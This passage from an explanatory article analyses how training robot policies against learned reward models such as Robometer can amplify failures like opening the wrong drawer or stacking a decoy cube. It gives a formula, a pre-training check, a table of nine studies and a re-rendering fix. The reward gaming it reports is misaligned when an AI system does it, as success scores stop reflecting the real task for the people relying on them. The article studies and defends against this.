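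Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures (0.64 against 0.61), yet both became more common. The earlier formula for training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ explains why. Let $\eta = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\eta$ means harder training. If an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, starts with probability $p_0(c)$, the formula gives it the new probability

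$$p_\eta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}]}.$$

The numerator averages over attempts with that outcome and the denominator over all attempts, both from the starting policy. When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta r}$ is close to $1+\eta r$, which gives

$$p_\eta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1+\eta\left(\bar r_c-\bar r\right)\right],$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. With light training, an outcome therefore grows if its average reward is above the overall average. It doesn't have to beat success.

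The overall average for the drawer task was 0.32, because the other failures scored only about 0.18. Under the approximation with $\eta = 0.5$, successes rise from 17.2% to 20.0% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 16.1%, while other failures fall from 68.7% to 63.9%. In a study that started from a second policy, where the researchers could follow individual starting conditions, training turned 302 of the other failures into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures.

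With harder training, the highest scores matter more than the averages. If most of the top scores go to wrong-object failures, training can replace successes with these failures, which lowers the success rate. Luo and colleagues saw this in some runs with a more restricted kind of policy.

The right comparison group depends on how the policy behaves. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so the main alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the target. In one arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted that decoy stacks would become more common, and their share of attempts rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the researchers predicted no increase, and decoy stacks disappeared.

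### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a developer can apply it before training anything:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with. On the drawer task these are all attempts, and in stacking they are the target stacks.

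In the experiments, this took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person could label a few hundred videos by hand.

Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies. The last column below compares the change in wrong-object failures with the change after training on a true reward from the simulator.

| Task and starting conditions | Reward | Prediction | Wrong-object failures, before → after | Difference from true reward (points) |
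|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer | growth* | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward-8B | growth | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer's recipe | growth | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | growth* | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, first policy | Re-rendered Robometer | no growth | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Robometer | growth | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
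| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | Robometer | no growth | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red and blue decoys | Robometer | no growth | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Re-rendered Robometer | no growth | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions held. The researchers made seven of them before training, and asterisks mark the other two. If the seven were independent, random yes/no guesses would get them all right less than 1% of the time. The result is still impressive even though they aren't fully independent, since several share a task, a starting policy or a reward model.

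Average scores were also more informative than AUROC in the experiments with restricted policies. Across the drawer settings that used Robometer, the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the overall average correlated at 0.80 with the measured change, compared with 0.10 for the initial AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

The re-rendered reward in the table gives the robot nothing for moving the wrong drawer. After each simulated attempt, the system puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the frames again and passes them to Robometer. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points, and wrong-object failures were about as common as with the true reward. The method needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also made fewer wrong-object failures on the real arm.

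Easier fixes didn't work. Training more gently only slowed the growth, and giving zero reward whenever another object moved failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

The experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the real-robot trials cover only the drawer. Each policy was specialized for one task, so a general-purpose robot policy might behave differently. The formula is only approximate for full training, which can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

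A developer also has to know which failure to look for, and the starting policy has to produce that failure often enough to measure. If the robot opened the wrong drawer once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 512 would contain no examples to score about 60% of the time. These rare failures are the kind Fluri and colleagues warn about in their proof.
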